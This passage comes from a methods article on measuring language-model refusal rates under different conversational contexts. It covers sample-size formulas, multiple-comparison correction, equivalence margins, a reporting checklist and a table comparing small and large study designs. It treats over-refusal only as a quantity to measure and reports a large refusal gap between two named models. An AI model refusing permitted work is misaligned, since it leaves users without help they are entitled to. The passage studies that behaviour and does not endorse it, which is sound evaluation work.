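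To establish that the ranking reversed, the evaluator must show that A refuses significantly more than B in one arm and significantly less in the other. A significant interaction isn't enough. The evaluator should also decide beforehand whether to test in percentage points or log-odds. Percentage points are the natural choice if the published comparison uses them.

Interactions need a lot of data. Miller's sample-size formula, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% level, reduces here to

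N ≈ 7.84 · (variance of the differences) / δ²

If a fifth of the requests change label between arms, detecting a 5-point effect on one model takes about 620 requests. Detecting a 5-point change in the gap between two models takes about 1,240, assuming the two models' label changes are unrelated. With the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, the smallest detectable change in the gap would be about 8 points.

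Each additional comparison also adds a chance of a false positive. Nine models with three context arms each make 27 tests. If context had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 0.05 level would be 75%. Holm's correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/27, the next with 0.05/26, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, applies Holm's correction or a less strict alternative to every pair of models, including pairs the user might not have planned to report. Agreeing on the main comparisons before collecting data limits the number of tests.

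An effect that fails such a test isn't necessarily zero. To claim that context makes no practical difference, an evaluator should name a margin in advance, say 3 points, and show that the whole interval lies inside it.

### What to report, and what it costs

A reader needs the following to interpret a refusal rate or repeat the measurement:

- which quantity the rate estimates, and the weights if it is an average
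- the system prompt and every earlier turn, who wrote them, and how orders were matched to requests
- the cold rate, and each arm's difference from it with an interval
- refusals, partial answers, clarifying questions and provider blocks as separate figures for each arm
- the number of requests, orders, demonstration sets and repeats, and the spread between orders
- for own turns, how often the model gave the intended opening reply
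- the model version, provider, date, temperature, token limit and judge
- all the comparisons made, and the correction for them

(For a model that the evaluator serves, Kadadekar would add the batch setting, which should match the one in actual use.)

This table shows what each of two possible designs requires. The detectable effects are based on 80% power, a standard deviation of 5 points between orders, and a fifth of requests changing label. They are calculated for one reply per request, so the second reply in the large design should make slightly smaller effects detectable.

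| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | 6 |
| Test requests | 200 | 1,000 |
| Arms, including cold | 3 | 5 |
| Orders in each context arm | 10 | 50 |
| Replies per request in each arm | 1 | 2 |
| Replies to test requests | 1,200 | 60,000 |
| Labels from two judges | 2,400 | 120,000 |
| Extra replies if each context has one own turn | 800 | 48,000 |
| Detectable effect on one model | About 10 points | About 4 points |
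| Detectable change in the gap between two models | About 14 points | About 6 points |

The small design would easily detect a shift as large as the 52-point difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It would probably miss a 5-point change, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked models.
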